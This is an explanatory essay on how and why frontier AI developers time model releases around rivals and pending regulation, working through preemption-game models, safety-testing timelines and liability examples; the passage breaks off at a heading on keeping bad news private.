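# Strategic timing of frontier AI releases: rivals, regulation and first-mover advantage

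## What is strategic release timing?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train such models, and each largely chooses its own public release dates. Strategic release timing means choosing a date because a rival may launch first or because new government rules will soon apply.

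The day matters to the company because a model's lead is short. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to many companies' models. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. (Buyers on OpenRouter can switch supplier by editing one line of code, so the loss is probably slower among large firms with negotiated contracts.)

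The release date matters to people outside the firm because a release can hurt them. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, define the harm externality of an AI release as the damage to society minus the part the firm must pay for. If an unsafe model does $100 million of damage and the courts make its developer pay $20 million, the externality is $80 million, and the developer has that much less reason to wait for another round of tests.

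### From a trained model to a public one

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the steps the company takes before launching a model. Staff first predict what the new model will be able to do, by comparing it with existing ones, and work out how it might contribute to a catastrophe. They test it, usually without safeguards, to learn the worst it could do. Then they add safeguards and judge the risk that remains. One of two executives, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, approves the launch, asks for more testing or requires more protection. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

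Developers apply different safeguards at different points in the schedule. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training that teaches a model to refuse, monitoring users, and limiting who gets access. A developer in a hurry cannot go back and filter the data after training, but it can launch with limited monitoring and improve it later.

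The public is rarely the first to use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with different protections at each point. Many developers add a staged release, in which a few selected users get access before the public does. "Staged release" used to have a narrower meaning. The essay *Staged release* describes how OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months of 2019, from the weakest in February to the strongest in November, and used the intervals to look for problems. Now that most companies sell access over the internet and keep the model itself, the term covers almost any limited start, whether with fewer users, a weaker version or some functions switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists staged deployment among its methods of access control.

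Choosing who gets a model first can be a safety measure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses releases in which a developer gives a new model first to people who defend computer systems, so that attackers are limited to the previous generation for a while. Its worked example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Testing by outsiders is the easiest of these steps to shorten, since it comes late and the developer decides when it starts. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the durations that developers and testers have published. An AI model did the research, and a human spot-checked it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Another tester,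 Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Many developers publish no duration, so these cases may not be typical.

A developer can also shorten the staged release to a few days or skip it, and publish documentation after the release. Meta promises a report on each model's risks "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but sets no date. Other steps are harder to speed up. Ending a training run early produces a weaker model, and a developer can't get the chips needed to serve millions of users within a week.

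### A definition that rests on an imagined date

Release timing is strategic when a rival or a pending rule leads a developer to choose a different release date than it otherwise would. The unhurried date is the one it would have chosen with neither.

The comparison has to take the finished model as given and consider only when its developer would have let people use it. With no rivals at all, the company might have trained the model years later or never, so every frontier release would otherwise count as strategic. The regulation also has to be pending, because a company that keeps a product out of a country where an existing law forbids it is complying with that law. Such delays are common responses to regulation, but few people would call them a manoeuvre. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by four companies and finds that 68 came late to those markets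 or never came. It tentatively attributes 56 of those mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

A strategic release date can be early or late. A developer may hold back so that a rival takes the first risks. A strategic date also need not be reckless, since a company might finish every planned test and still bring the launch forward by two weeks. An unhurried date is not necessarily good for society. Choi and colleagues show that even a firm with no competitor generally picks a different release date from the one that would serve the public best, because it ignores part of the harm and part of the benefit.

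### Three motives

Suppose a developer called Alder has a finished model and would release it on 1 October if it had no rivals and no new rules were coming.

Alder learns that a competitor will present a similar model on 15 September, so it launches on the 10th to beat its rival. It hopes for a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in profit, market share or influence over rules that comes from being early. Choi and colleagues name several possible sources of this advantage: early users supply data that improve the model, a strong model helps its developer build the next one, and customers who have arranged their work around one supplier find it hard to switch. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs a customer more than they would gain from a better rival product. A model in which two firms each gain by moving just before the other is called a preemption game.

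Regulation can give a company a reason to time a release even when it has no competitors. If a law required every model launched from 1 September to pass three months of testing by a government laboratory, Alder could launch on 28 August to be on the market before the rule applied.

In the third case, no law exists, but a parliamentary committee will begin drafting one in the autumn. Alder launches on 1 August with its own safety checklist. It hopes that by the time the committee meets, thousands of businesses will depend on the model and the checklist will look like normal practice. Alder is setting a precedent for later rules. This benefit is the least certain of the three and the slowest to arrive, and competitors can share it because the same favourable law will apply to them.

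Real companies can have all these motives at once, and a single date can serve them all.

### Three ways to get ahead of a rule

People often say that a company released a model "to get ahead of regulation". The phrase covers three different mechanisms.

A developer may release a model before a new rule takes effect to win an exemption for existing products. Legislators often write a grandfather clause, which exempts products already on the market from a new rule or gives them longer to comply. Where such a clause exists, a lawyer can estimate the legal value of the launch date in advance. In EU law, the relevant event is "placing on the market", which means first making a product available in the Union. Without a grandfather clause, rushing the release gains the developer little, because the rule will apply to the model anyway.

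A developer can also release a model after a law takes effect but before authorities can punish breaches of it. GovAI notes that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models came into force in August 2025 but became enforceable only from August 2026. A developer that launches in such an interval has the same duties as one that launches later, but it cannot yet be penalised for breaching them. This is most useful to a developer that doubts it could pass an inspection.

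The last mechanism is that a release can change what lawmakers later find practical. Once hospitals and schools use a product every day, banning it becomes disruptive and unpopular, and if the developer has published open weights (the trained parameters, free for anyone to download), nobody can recall the copies. A company can also supply the standard that officials later adopt. OpenAI says that it will work with other developers on safety standards, "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". That promise doesn't imply any launch date, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't intend to wait for legislators before establishing a working practice.

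A company that wants its model on the market before a rule applies may be seeking either of the first two mechanisms, an exemption or an enforcement gap. You can check whether the launch gained anything by reading the statute. A company that wants to set a precedent is relying on the third, influence on later law, and proving that influence requires showing that the drafters would have written something else without the launch.

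### Why motive is hard to prove

Nobody observes when a company would have launched if it hadn't hurried. Outsiders see that Alder launched on 10 September, but not that it would otherwise have launched on 1 October, a date perhaps nobody at Alder ever wrote down. Several ordinary causes also move launch dates earlier or later.

Readiness is the most obvious reason that release dates move. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after a security incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Without that announcement, an outsider tracking launches would have seen a gap and could only have guessed at the reason. Governments also move dates directly. *The US government asks OpenAI to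 slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer.

A company may delay a launch because it expects to run short of computing capacity, a reason unrelated to its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes the Chinese developer Moonshot AI doing much the same after launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

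Fundraising can also affect timing. A developer about to raise money or sell shares benefits from a well-received launch a few weeks beforehand, whatever its competitors are doing. This motive is especially hard to separate from rivalry, because investors ask how the company compares with its competitors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed to list its shares, concludes that the company will not slow its development alone and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. If Anthropic had launched a model in the same month as the filing, the listing and competition with rivals would both have explained the date.

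### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of strategic timing is internal documents from before the launch, especially a message that names two dates and gives the reason for moving from one to the other. Published policies are weaker evidence. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause proves that the company had planned for such a case, but not that it used the clause in any particular launch.

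Testimony from people who took part in the decision comes next, and sworn testimony is worth more than an interview. Witnesses forget, and some have a quarrel with their former employer. A company's public account of its own motives deserves even more suspicion. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause in September 2026 had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That may well be true, but the claim was also useful to OpenAI, because in the same post they were asking every other developer to accept the same limits.

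Shortened testing ranks third. A developer that planned four weeks of testing and allowed one gave up testing it had wanted in order to meet a date, though the cut alone doesn't show whether the cause was a rival, a rule or an investor. Sometimes shorter testing has an innocent explanation. When reports appeared in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", as The Decoder reported. Determining whether automation or a deadline explains the shorter reviews would require a list of the tests OpenAI dropped.

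Patterns across many launches rank below that because they can arise by coincidence, although one could argue for the reverse order, since a large sample guards against picking out the one suspicious case. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading developer's median frontier release comes one week after a rival's. That gap need not indicate a race, because rivals release comparable models almost continuously in their data. If rival launches fell at random, one every ten days on average, a developer that ignored them completely would also show a median gap of about a week. A pattern is evidence of strategy only when the launches cluster more tightly than chance would produce.

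A single suggestive date is the weakest evidence of strategic timing, and the kind news stories use most readily. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American companies launched new products in quick succession, and some observers inferred that these companies hold finished models in reserve to respond to competitors. Taboga grants that this explanation fits the sequence of events but finds no public evidence that confirms it.

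## Why might rival developers release earlier than either would like?

Two rival developers may both release earlier than they would like because each can gain by launching just before the other. If Alder plans to launch on 1 October, Birch can gain by launching on 30 September. Alder foresees this and has a reason to move to the 29th. In the 1980s, economists worked out where this undercutting stops for firms adopting new technology, and a recent model of AI releases builds on their answer.

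### When firms fix their dates in advance

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) studies two identical firms deciding when to install a cost-cutting technology. Installing early gives a firm more years of higher profit, partly at its rival's expense, but installation costs less if the firm waits. Each firm has to choose its date at the start and can't change it after seeing what the other does.

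Suppose two steelmakers each make a profit of $10 million a year. A new furnace costs $100 million today, its price falls by 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. If only one firm has the furnace, it earns $20 million a year and its rival's profit falls to $9 million. Once both have it, each earns $14 million.

The first furnace adds $10 million a year to its owner's profit. The second adds only $5 million, because it raises the late buyer's annual profit from $9 million to $14 million. A firm should wait as long as delay saves more in price and interest than it costs in profit. Delay saves $20 million a year at the start. The saving falls to $10 million a year after 6.9 years, when the first buyer should act, and to $5 million after 13.9 years, when the second should. So two identical firms buy seven years apart. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*,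 showed that this staggering persists even with infinitely many firms.

Buying the furnace first is more profitable, with future profits minus the furnace's cost worth $110 million in today's money to the first buyer and about $101 million to the second.

### When firms can react

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) dropped the assumption that firms can commit in advance to a purchase date in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Without that commitment, the second steelmaker won't settle for $101 million when it could order a furnace a month before its rival and collect almost $110 million. The rival reasons the same way, so the first purchase moves from 6.9 years to 6.8, then to 6.7, and so on.

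Each step earlier makes the furnace more expensive and leading less valuable. The firms stop moving earlier when leading is worth no more than following, which with these numbers happens at 1.6 years. One firm buys then, and the other still waits until 13.9 years. Each ends up with just under $98 million, compared with the $100 million it would have had if nobody had invented the furnace.

Economists call the extra profit from being first a rent, and say that the race dissipates it. Chance decides who leads: in the equilibrium that Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes, each of two identical firms goes first with probability one half. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own.)

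Fudenberg and Tirole found, however, that both firms can wait and adopt together late if the gain from going first is small enough.

*The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) tests whether real firms race like this, using businesses at isolated highway exits in the United States. If firms raced, the first would open with less traffic where traffic was growing faster. If they committed to dates in advance, the amount of traffic at which the first one opened would not depend on growth. Gas stations fit the racing pattern. Restaurants did not, and neither did hotels as a group, but three-star hotels taken alone did, which suggests that racing is strongest when the products are close substitutes.

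Older evidence is mixed too. Hoppe's survey cites a study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that papers were less likely to adopt the new offset presses if their only local competitor had closed. It also cites a study of British machine tools that found little sign that the order of adoption mattered.

AI developers look more like Fudenberg and Tirole's firms than Reinganum's, since they learn of a rival's launch the same day and can change their own plans. They know less about what the rival is preparing, which may slow them down. Hoppe reports a 1992 result by Hendricks that uncertainty about a competitor's ability to innovate delays the first adoption and preserves part of the leader's gain.

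### A model of AI releases

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a working paper marked preliminary, carries the argument over to frontier models. Two developers start work at the same moment, and each chooses one release date, t. The quality of the model at that date is q(t), which rises with development time but ever more slowly. Users value a model of that quality at v(q). Money earned later is worth less, at a discount rate r. The firm that releases first gets a share α (alpha) of the market, somewhere between one half and the whole, and the second gets 1 - α. If they tie, they split it equally. A developer's payoff is

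e^(-rt) × v(q(t)) × market share.

A firm with no rival has the whole market whenever it launches, so it only has to weigh quality against delay. Its best launch date is when the percentage gain in value from a little more development has fallen to r.

Qi's example sets v(q) = q and q(t) = 1 - e^(-t), so that quality climbs from zero towards one, with a discount rate of r = 0.1. Quality grows at the proportional rate e^(-t) / (1 - e^(-t)). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives e^(-t) = 1/11, so t = ln 11 = 2.40. Quality is then 10/11, or 0.909, and the discounted value of the whole market is 0.787 × 0.909 = 0.715.

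Now let Alder and Birch compete, with α = 0.6. If Alder has already launched, Birch has nothing left to race for. It will get 40% of the market whenever it arrives, so it takes its time and launches at 2.40, earning 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. The first release comes at the date when leading pays exactly as much:

0.6 × e^(-0.1t) × (1 - e^(-t)) = 0.286.

Dividing by 0.6 gives e^(-0.1t) × (1 - e^(-t)) = 0.477. At t = 0.72 the left side is 0.931 × 0.513, or about 0.477, so the first release comes at t = 0.72 with a quality of 0.51. If one unit of time is a year, a model that should have taken about 29 months comes out after less than nine, with a little over half the quality it would have had at 29.

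The payoffs at other dates show why undercutting stops where it does.

| Date of first release | Quality | Payoff to leader | Payoff to each in a tie | Payoff to follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

If both developers wait until time 2.40, each earns 0.36. But either could launch a moment earlier and earn 0.43, leaving the other with 0.29. Each has the same incentive to launch first at 1.50 and at 1.00. At 0.50 the incentive is gone, because the model is so poor that a developer would rather let its rival go first. Both end up with 0.29 instead of the 0.36 they would have earned by waiting until 2.40, a loss of 20%.

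A bigger prize for the leader brings the first release forward and lowers both firms' earnings. If the leader's share α is 0.7, the follower gets 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215. The leader gets the same amount by releasing when e^(-0.1t) × (1 - e^(-t)) reaches 0.307. This happens at about t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Each firm then earns 40% less than if both had waited.

### One early release or two?

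Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date in equilibrium, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs. With α = 0.6, if both developers release at 0.72, each earns half of 0.477, or about 0.24. A developer that let the other release first and waited until 2.40 would earn 0.29. So if Alder is about to launch at 0.72, Birch should wait, and the outcome is one early release and one late one, as in Fudenberg and Tirole.

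Qi's own equations also support this. The condition that fixes the early date already assumes that the follower waits until 2.40, and the proof mentions in passing that firms must randomise to avoid a tie. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) rules out ties explicitly by assuming that if two firms try to enter at the same instant, one gets in at random and the other can reconsider.

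In this preemption game, the leader rushes its release, while the follower takes its time and launches a much better product. The theory therefore does not predict a cluster of launches in the same week.

### Splitting the loss to society

So far we have considered only the developers' losses. Qi adds harm to the public, and assumes that a model of quality q does outsiders (1 - q)² of harm, which falls to zero for a perfect model. The firms ignore this harm when they choose their release dates. A planner choosing both dates for society as a whole would take it into account and wait until time 2.64.

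The actual date is therefore too early for two reasons, which Qi separates by using the single firm's date, 2.40, as an intermediate point. The loss from moving the release from 2.64 to 2.40 comes from the ignored safety externality, since a firm without competitors would cause it too. The loss from moving it from 2.40 to the racing date is the preemption distortion.

With α = 0.7, Qi puts social welfare at 0.705 on the best release date, 0.702 on the date a single firm would choose, and -0.587 when both firms release at 0.38. The externality therefore accounts for 0.003 of the loss and preemption for 1.289, or more than 99%. Making the harm ten times as severe hardly changes these proportions. If the second developer waits until 2.40, as it should, welfare is about 0.06 and the preemption loss is halved, but it is still far larger than the loss from the externality.

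Damage to safety accounts for about two thirds of the "preemption distortion" in this model. When both developers release at 0.38 instead of 2.40, the value of the AI models to users falls by 0.41 and the harm to outsiders rises by 0.88. In this example, the race causes the damage. A lone developer would have done little harm, because the extra development that makes its product more profitable also happens to make it safe.

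*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that developers might not slow down even if they suffered from the harm themselves. It considers the extreme case of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every kind of human mental work), and assumes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe hits both developers equally, whoever caused it.

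Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that whichever system comes first has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would mean a loss of 1,000 for each developer. Leading is worth 0.9 × 100 - 0.1 × 1,000 = -10. Coming second is worth -100, because the rival's system carries the same risk and the second developer wins no prize. Each therefore prefers to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed anything. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000 instead, the figures would be -910 and -1,000. Leading would still be better by 90, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same for both developers. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

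The size of the disaster cancels out only if the risk is the same whoever leads and whenever they do so. If Birch used the time Alder waited to do another six months of testing, the risk would fall and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. As Tan notes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the stage before it starts and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Also, few commercial releases resemble a contest in which the runner-up gets nothing.

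### Is the leader's share really fixed?

Qi's model depends most on the assumption that market share jumps suddenly when a developer launches first. A developer permanently gets 60% of the market whether it launches one minute or two years before its rival. The follower's share doesn't depend on quality either. In the worked example, Birch releases a model of quality 0.91 while Alder is selling one of quality 0.51, but Birch still gets only 40%.

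Smirnov and Wait give an example in which the leader's share grows with the length of its lead, from 50% with no lead to about 70% after one unit of time and 82% after two. If this rule replaces the fixed 60%, the race in Qi's example can disappear. The follower now loses customers with each day of delay, so after about t = 0.98 its best reply to a launch is to launch at once. If Alder moves its launch from 2.40 to 2.30, Birch launches the same day, and the two share the market with slightly worse models. Alder could launch much earlier, say at 0.70, to build a real lead, but it would earn about 0.27 instead of 0.36. Neither gains by hurrying, so both can wait until 2.40, which is Fudenberg and Tirole's late joint adoption.

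It works only if Birch has a finished model and can release it almost immediately. A developer that needs two months for final tests or to find enough computing capacity can't respond that quickly, so the temptation to release first returns. The size and duration of the leader's advantage are empirical questions.

Quality can also give the advantage to the later firm. In *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), profits depend on the difference in quality between two firms' products. One possible outcome is still a race. In the other, the first firm enters on its preferred date, its rival doesn't try to enter earlier, and the later firm makes more money with the better product. This second outcome requires buyers to differ enough in how much they care about quality. That seems plausible for AI models, since a software company and a casual user want different things, though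 for many routine tasks people will accept any model that is good enough.

By contrast, another feature of Qi's set-up understates the pressure to release early, because the leader gets only its 60% even while it is the only firm on the market. In the furnace example and in Dutta and colleagues' model, the first firm has the whole market until the second arrives, which makes leading more attractive.

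### Unequal firms, and more than two of them

Qi also concludes that a developer whose model improves faster than its rival's will race harder. The derivation looks wrong, because it compares what the fast firm earns by leading with what the slow firm earns by following, and no single firm chooses between those two outcomes.

Suppose Birch's model improves at half the speed of Alder's, with α = 0.6 again. Birch would not want to release first before about t = 1.14, because its model is too weak until then. Alder can safely wait until just before that date and release at a quality of 0.68. Against an equal rival, it would have had to release at t = 0.72, with a quality of 0.51. As a competitor catches up, the leader therefore has to release earlier and at a lower quality.

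In Qi's model, adding competitors leads to earlier releases. With three firms and α = 0.6, each follower can expect only 20% of the market, so following is less attractive and the first release moves from 0.72 to about 0.28. But it is odd to assume that the leader keeps 60% however many rivals it has, and that the followers don't race for second place. Bollinger and colleagues cite Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), who extended Fudenberg and Tirole's game to more firms and found that the first entry never comes earlier with more than two firms than with two, and may come later. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether a fifth frontier developer would make the other four release earlier.

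### Does more time make a model safer?

In Qi's model, a better product is always a safer one. That fits some of what developers do in the last months before a launch, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and looking for ways around its safeguards, but it fits less well when they spend the time making the model more capable.

The assumption that further development makes a release safer may not hold for software security. *The Oracle's Gambit* models a public release as giving the same new tool to attackers and defenders. For any single flaw, the attacker can expect to have a working attack before the defender ships a repair. A more capable model can then do more damage on its first day than a weaker one would have, so further development helps only if the safeguards improve faster than the capabilities.

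How much a hurried release harms the public depends on what the developer would have done with the extra months. The race does harm if the developer would have used them to test and fix the model, but an early launch might even be less dangerous if the developer would otherwise have trained a stronger model with the same safeguards.

### What changes when releases repeat

In these models, each developer releases once and its product never changes. Frontier developers actually release several AI models a year, and a typical version loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks. This weakens both the reason to wait and the reason to hurry. A mediocre model does its developer less lasting damage if a better one soon replaces it, but releasing first also brings a smaller advantage, because developers compete again with the next release.

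The prize is even larger if winning one round helps a developer win the next, for example through better data or more money for training. Hoppe describes a model by Riordan and Salant (1994) in which firms can upgrade repeatedly. When they compete fiercely on price, the same firm makes every upgrade, always just in time to preempt its rival. When price competition is weaker, the two may take turns.

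Other models in which firms move repeatedly produce less haste. In *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, Mookherjee and Ray (1991) model a dominant firm that can adopt a series of improvements, while smaller competitors gradually copy the latest one it has adopted. The dominant firm spaces out its improvements, so periods of innovation alternate with periods of copying. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* examines two firms that repeatedly add capacity in a market that grows unpredictably. When demand is volatile enough, they invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society, and under a wide range of realistic conditions competing to invest first doesn't eliminate their profits.

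Repetition also makes retaliation possible. If the game in Qi's example, with α = 0.6, is played over and over, Alder and Birch can each wait until 2.40 in every round, on the understanding that if one releases earlier, both will race from then on. Releasing early raises a developer's payoff from 0.36 to 0.43 once, a gain of 0.07. In every later round it earns 0.29 instead of 0.36, a loss of 0.07. The understanding holds as long as each developer gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. At a discount rate of 0.1, a round that comes 2.40 later has a weight of 0.79, well above one half, so waiting is worthwhile. A larger α doesn't change this threshold, because it raises the gain from releasing early and the loss from retaliation by the same amount.

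A developer that is close to running out of money, or that believes the next model will decide everything, may give later rounds less than half the weight. Detecting a breach is even harder, because Birch can't observe when Alder would have released without rushing. If Alder's model is ready early one year, Birch may mistake an ordinary launch for a breach and start the race that both wanted to avoid.

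## When does competition make developers wait?

The developers in Qi's model know exactly how good their product will be on any date, but a real developer with a finished AI model is unsure whether it is safe. It can learn more by testing the model privately, releasing it, or watching what happens when a rival releases a similar one. The last option gives it a reason to let the rival go first. Choi and colleagues include all three ways of learning in a two-period model and find that competition can make firms release either earlier or later than would be best for them jointly.

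### One developer and an uncertain product

Suppose Alder has no competitor. Its model is unsafe with probability λ (lambda). A safe model earns a profit of 1 in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes an accident in the period of its release, which costs Alder L in liability, and Alder then withdraws it. The second period counts δ (delta) times as much as the first. If Alder releases at once, it can expect

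(1 - λ) - λL + δ(1 - λ).

Alder can instead spend the first period testing. The test catches an unsafe model with probability β (beta) and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Alder releases in the second period, and the whole plan is worth

δ[(1 - λ) - λ(1 - β)L].

With L = 4, δ = 1 and β = 0.8, releasing immediately is worth 2 - 6λ and testing first is worth 1 - 1.8λ. Alder therefore releases immediately if λ is below 0.238, tests first if λ is between 0.238 and 0.556, and never releases if λ is above 0.556, because even a model that has passed the test is then too risky.

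At λ = 0.22, Alder releases even though it expects to lose 0.10 in the first period (0.78 in profit against 0.88 in liability). Releasing reveals whether the model is safe, while the test misses one unsafe model in five, and the better information is worth 0.176, more than the expected loss. If the test were perfect, Alder would learn nothing extra from releasing, so it would wait. If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe models, Alder would not use it. It would release immediately if λ were below one third and would not release otherwise.

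### Two developers with perfect tests

Now suppose Birch has a comparable model, also unsafe with probability λ = 0.22. Let ρ be the correlation between the two risks. At ρ = 0 the risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe. The probability that both are safe is (1 - λ)² + ρλ(1 - λ), which is 0.694 when ρ = 0.5.

Two firms on the market at the same time split it equally, unless one released alone in the first period and its model proved safe. That firm keeps a share k of the second-period market, and the latecomer gets 1 - k. Here k plays the same role as α in Qi's model. As before, L = 4 and δ = 1. Both firms have perfect tests, so any early release is due to competition.

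If Birch waits and Alder releases, Alder has the whole first-period market and expects to lose 0.10 on it. In the second period, having been first matters only if both models are safe, since Birch's test keeps an unsafe one off the market. Alder then gets k instead of a half. Its gain from releasing early is

-0.10 + 0.694 × (k - 0.5).

If Birch releases early too, Alder serves only half the first-period market and expects to lose 0.05. In the second period it gets a half where it would otherwise have had 1 - k, so its gain is

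-0.05 + 0.694 × (k - 0.5).

| First mover's later share, k | Gain if Birch waits | Gain if Birch releases early | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | -0.065 | -0.015 | Both wait |
| 0.60 | -0.031 | 0.019 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 0.70 | 0.039 | 0.089 | Both release early |

The outcome changes at k = 0.572 and again at k = 0.644. Each firm earns 0.433 if both wait and 0.383 if both release early. These payoffs are the same for any k because neither firm ends up ahead when they move together. Choi and colleagues call an early release by both firms a race to the bottom.

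At k = 0.6, Alder releases early only if it expects Birch to. Choi and colleagues name this case after the "fear of missing out". A rumour that Birch is about to launch, even a false one, could start the race. Reassurance would prevent it, because a firm that is confident its rival will wait doesn't want to release early. At k = 0.7, Alder wants to go first even if Birch promises to wait.

I'd expect this middle case to be less common than the model implies, were it not that so much depends on how liability works.

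Choi and colleagues assume that a firm with half the market bears half the damage, so a firm that releases early loses less if its rival has released too. This assumption fits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, much better than it fits a single attack by one malicious user. If Alder had to bear the full damage of 4 whatever its market share, it would lose 0.49 in the first period by releasing alongside Birch, more than any first-mover share could make up. The fear of missing out would then disappear, and at k = 0.7 only one of the two would release early.

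### Letting the rival go first

Imperfect tests create the opposite problem. Take two models so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), and raise the chance that they are unsafe to 0.3. The tests now catch only 70% of unsafe models, and being first is worth little, with k = 0.55. L and δ stay as they were. Alder's expected profits are:

| | Birch releases early | Birch waits |
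| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder releases early | 0.100 | -0.115 |
| Alder waits | 0.315 | 0.044 |

If Alder releases its model while Birch waits, Alder bears the whole risk of an accident. If the model fails, Birch scraps its own and loses nothing, and if it succeeds, Birch enters with a product it now knows to be safe and takes 45% of the market. The same reasoning applies to Alder, so each prefers to wait whatever the other does. Both end up relying on their own mediocre tests and earn 0.044, when they could have earned 0.100 by releasing together.

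Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It happens only when tests leave real doubt and the reward for being first is modest. In the example, Alder would go first alone only if k were above about 0.78.

The effect of competition also depends on the level of risk. Choi and colleagues analyse the general case, with imperfect tests and partly correlated risks, for L = 1 and δ = 1. As the chance of an unsafe model rises, the typical problem is first a race to the bottom and then insufficient entry. Eventually the risk is so high that no firm would release early even if the firms coordinated. More accurate tests don't reliably help, because both problems tend to be worst at middling accuracy.

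A firm may also wait when the two models have nothing in common and the rival's release would teach it nothing about its own product. If being first brings little advantage and the rival's model will probably fail, the firm that waits has a good chance of entering the market after the rival has left.

"Insufficient" means that more early release would raise the firms' joint profit, but it might not benefit the public. In the example with ρ = 1, an early release by both firms benefits society only if the damage from an accident would be less than about 4.8 times the benefit of a safe model in one period, counting both profits and benefits to users. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible damage is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best if nobody releases early. In that case, the firms' reluctance to go first would protect the public from a release that would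 raise the firms' joint profit.

### Why similar models make both problems worse

Similarity encourages a race because it makes it more likely that both products will be safe. If both are safe, the two firms compete in the second-period market, where the first mover has an advantage. The effect is small in the example with perfect tests. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases the chance that both models are safe from 0.61 to 0.78, but lowers the value of k above which both firms rush only from 0.66 to 0.63.

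The correlation ρ has a larger effect on what a firm can learn from its rival. Suppose the chance of an unsafe model is 22% and Alder's test, which catches 80% of unsafe models, finds no problem. Alder's estimate of the risk falls to 5%. Then Birch's model causes an accident. If ρ is 0.2, Alder's estimate rises to 11%, still below the 20% at which a release stops being profitable when L = 4, so Alder goes ahead. If ρ is 0.5, it rises to 24% and Alder drops the product. Birch's launch would have saved Alder from a release with an expected loss, and a firm that expects to learn this much has a reason to let its rival launch first.

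There is some evidence from medicine that firms respond to each other's failures. Krieger (2021), cited in *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025), found that drug companies become more likely to abandon a project when a rival using similar technology gives up, even though they then face less competition.

It is less clear how similar frontier models are in this sense. Choi and colleagues point out that developers build most language applications on a small number of underlying models, so the applications inherit those models' faults. This is good evidence that products built on the same model share risks, but weaker evidence about Alder and Birch, which train their own models and add their own safeguards, though they may well use similar methods and data.

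Waiting to learn from a rival's accident also helps a firm only if the accident leaves that firm unharmed. If a disaster at Birch led governments to close the whole market or frightened customers away from every developer, Alder would lose much of what it hoped to gain by waiting.

### Keeping bad news private

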